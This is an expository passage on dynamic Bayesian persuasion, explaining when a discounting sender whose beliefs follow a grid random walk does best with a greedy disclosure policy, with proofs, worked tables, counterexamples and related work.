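For a random walk on a grid, Arieli and colleagues can also say how much to persuade in each period. Number the grid points so that z₀ is the highest point below l, z₁ is the next point up, and z₋₁ is the next one down. Define

δ(Γ) = inf over j ≤ 0 of (l − zⱼ)/(l − zⱼ₋₁).

The ratio compares the distance to l after a step up with the distance before it. If the sender's belief starts at a single grid point below l and then follows the walk, and her discount factor is at most δ(Γ), then the greedy policy is optimal in every period.

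Such a sender can also reveal almost everything she learns. She publishes her posterior in each period until it reaches z₀. In the following period she either reports that it has fallen to z₋₁ or recommends adoption. If l is a grid point, the recommendation means that her posterior has reached l. If l lies between grid points, she sometimes recommends adoption after a fall to z₋₁, just often enough that her average posterior when she recommends it is l. The timing of adoption is the same as under the greedy policy, in which she says nothing until she recommends adoption.

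The proof works backwards from the last period, assuming that the greedy policy is optimal whenever fewer periods remain. By the result on interval policies, we then need to compare only two plans: being greedy today and tomorrow, or persuading some smaller interval today and being greedy tomorrow. For example, on the grid {0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} with l = 3/4, suppose the current posteriors have weight 0.8 at 1/4 and 0.2 at 1, and let the smaller interval be empty, so that the alternative is silence.

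| | Greedy twice | Silent, then greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption today | 0.3 | 0 |
| Adoption tomorrow | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weight left at 0 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Weight left at 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Total mass left | 0.7 | 0.6 |

#### The payoff over two periods

Silence produces more adoption here because half the weight at 1/4 moves up to 1/2. Weight at 1/2 is half as far below l as weight at 1/4, so the same weight at 1 can offset twice as much of it.

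The duality formula limits this gain in general. Suppose today's greedy policy reaches down to zⱼ, with zⱼ₊₁ still below l. Let A be the weight above zⱼ, and let S be the integral of x − l over that weight. Greedy adoption today is A + S/(l − zⱼ). After a period of silence, the choice c = 1/(l − zⱼ₊₁) shows that adoption can't exceed A + S/(l − zⱼ₊₁), because the weight that was at zⱼ or below has reached zⱼ₊₁ at most and contributes nothing to the integral. The ratio of these two amounts is at least

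(l − zⱼ₊₁)/(l − zⱼ) ≥ δ(Γ).

If the discount factor is at most δ(Γ), the loss from delay is therefore at least as large as the gain. If the greedy policy reaches down only to z₀, Arieli and colleagues show that using it in both periods persuades at least as much in total as staying silent in the first period and using it in the second, even without discounting. Applying this comparison to what remains after a partial recommendation extends the result to every interval policy.

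In the example, δ(Γ) is 1/2, but being greedy twice gives the higher two-period payoff for any discount factor up to 3/4.

#### The remainder after two periods

Greedy adoption also leaves behind a measure that is at least as good. The greedy policy persuades everything that the smaller interval would persuade today, plus some extra weight ψ with mean l. Under the alternative plan, ψ stays in the process, so tomorrow's measure is μ₂ + σ∘ψ instead of μ₂. The alternative plan could then persuade σ∘ψ, which still has mean l, together with ν₂, the measure that the greedy plan persuades tomorrow, and this would leave the same remainder as the greedy plan. But the alternative plan is greedy tomorrow, and greedy adoption removes at least as much weight above every x as any other choice with mean at least l. Its remainder therefore has tail weights no higher than those of the greedy plan's remainder.

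In the example, the tail weights at 0 and 1/2 are 0.7 and 0.35 after two greedy periods, and 0.6 and 0.2 after silence. This difference matters when the sender is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no final period, the sender earns 0.36 over the first two periods with silence and 0.3 with the greedy plan. But if the sender is greedy from then on, the sender earns 0.478 overall with the greedy plan and 0.462 with silence.

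#### Carrying the advantage forward

It remains to show that a better remainder is worth at least as much over the whole future. Suppose μ dominates λ. If a sender with λ persuades a part ν′, a sender with μ can copy her by sending ν′ through the two kernels that turn λ into a part of μ. The result is a part of μ with the same mass as ν′ and a mean of at least l. The same kernels turn what is left of λ into a part of what is left of μ, so μ's remainder still dominates. Random walks preserve dominance, so it also holds at the start of the next period. The sender with μ can therefore match the other sender's adoption in every period, and her best payoff is at least as high.

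This completes the induction. The greedy plan earns at least as much over two periods, and its remainder is worth at least as much afterwards. Results for an unlimited horizon follow by letting the number of periods grow.

Domination can compare measures of different total mass, and a step of the walk preserves it whichever grid points the measures occupy. Neither of the older orders has both properties, so neither supports this argument for every pair of measures. The Blackwell order can't compare remainders with masses 0.7 and 0.6. First-order dominance ranks them, but a step of the walk can destroy that ranking unless both measures lie on the same alternate grid points, as they do when the walk starts at a single point.

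### How impatient the sender has to be

The bound δ(Γ) depends on the spacing of the grid near l:

| Grid | δ(Γ) |
|---|---|
| Even steps of size ε, with l on the grid | 1/2 |
| Even steps of size ε, with l a distance ε′ < ε above a grid point | ε′/(ε′ + ε) |
| Posteriors from repeated binary signals of accuracy p, with l = 1/2 | 2p² − 2p + 1 |
| Even steps of size ε, with no points less than ε′ below l | ε′/(ε′ + ε) |

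On the standard grid, a bound of 1/2 means that the sender loses at least half the value of an adoption if it is delayed by one period. That is plausible if a period is the time between major clinical trials, but hardly plausible if new data arrive every day. The bound is even lower if l isn't on the grid. For example, it is 1/11 if l is a tenth of a step above a grid point.

In the third row, the sender starts from a prior below 1/2 and receives conditionally independent signals that match the product's quality with probability p. The bound is 0.52 for p = 0.6 and 0.82 for p = 0.9, and it approaches 1 as p does. When p is near 1, the two highest posteriors below l are both close to 0, so moving from one to the other barely reduces the distance to l and the sender gains little by waiting for it. A wide gap just below l has the same effect in the last row, where the bound approaches 1 as ε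 becomes small compared with ε′.

### When a patient sender should wait

The theorem also covers a sender who starts with some private information, as long as the possible posteriors lie on alternate grid points and have a mean below l. Some limit on patience is necessary for the theorem to hold for such senders. Arieli and colleagues prove that for every δ above √2/2 (about 0.707) and every sufficiently fine standard grid containing l, there is a distribution of initial beliefs for which the greedy policy isn't optimal.

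Their example puts almost all the weight two steps below l and a very small weight at 1. With the weight at 1, the sender can immediately persuade at most a quarter of the rest. If the sender waits one period, half of the rest moves up to one step below l, and the sender can then persuade all of that half with the same weight at 1.

To value what remains, let c now stand for the expected discount factor for the time the walk takes to rise by one step. (On a fine grid we can ignore the chance of reaching 0 first.) From one step below l, the walk reaches l in the next period with probability 1/2, and otherwise it has two steps to climb. So

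c = (δ/2)(1 + c²), which gives c = (1 − √(1 − δ²))/δ.

Greedy adoption leaves three quarters of the weight two steps below l, so its value is about 1/4 + (3/4)c². Waiting leaves half the weight three steps below l, and its value is about δ(1/2 + c³/2).

| δ | c | Greedy today | Silent today, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| 0.707 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.45 |
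| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.545 | 0.561 |

This leaves a gap between 1/2, below which the greedy policy is always optimal on this grid, and 0.707, above which it fails for some initial beliefs. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether the bound in their theorem is tight.

They also don't know whether a sender who starts with no private information should be greedy at every discount factor, either on the standard grid or with binary signals. The counterexample doesn't settle this, because its sender starts with beliefs spread over two distant points. It does show that the usual proof by backward induction won't work, because that proof requires greedy adoption to be best from every measure the sender might face, which is false for a patient sender.

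Results for related models don't resolve the question either. In *Markovian persuasion* (Lehrer and Shaiderman, 2026), the state changes over time, so the sender has to weigh a high payoff now against the effect of her disclosures on later payoffs. One could treat the sender's posterior as a changing state, but Arieli and colleagues note that earlier results on when greedy disclosure is optimal already become complicated with three states, and the posterior usually has many more possible values.

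Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a sender who sees evidence continuously and can blur her reports and choose when to stop. Her cost of delay is increasing and convex in time. They prove that she loses nothing by being fully transparent until she stops, provided that, by any date, blurred reports move the receiver's belief no more in total than full transparency could have. The proof applies the increasing convex order to stopping times instead of beliefs. For each policy that blurs reports, some transparent policy produces the same distribution of final posteriors and has a lower stopping time in this order.

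Without the limit on speed, blurring can be strictly better than full transparency. In their example, the sender stays silent until date 1, then reduces all her evidence to whether it favours the good state, which would give a posterior of 1/3 or 2/3. She releases a noisy version of this summary very quickly and persuades the receiver half the time. Under full transparency, the posterior reaches the level needed for persuasion by date 1 with probability below 1/2, because moderately favourable evidence can't be pooled with strongly favourable evidence. The blurred policy is therefore better if the penalty for delay beyond a date shortly after 1 is large enough.

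The transparency result doesn't extend directly to a sender who discounts adoption. Her loss from persuading someone in period t instead of period 1 is 1 − δᵗ⁻¹, which is increasing but concave in t, so a lower position in the increasing convex order doesn't guarantee a smaller expected loss.
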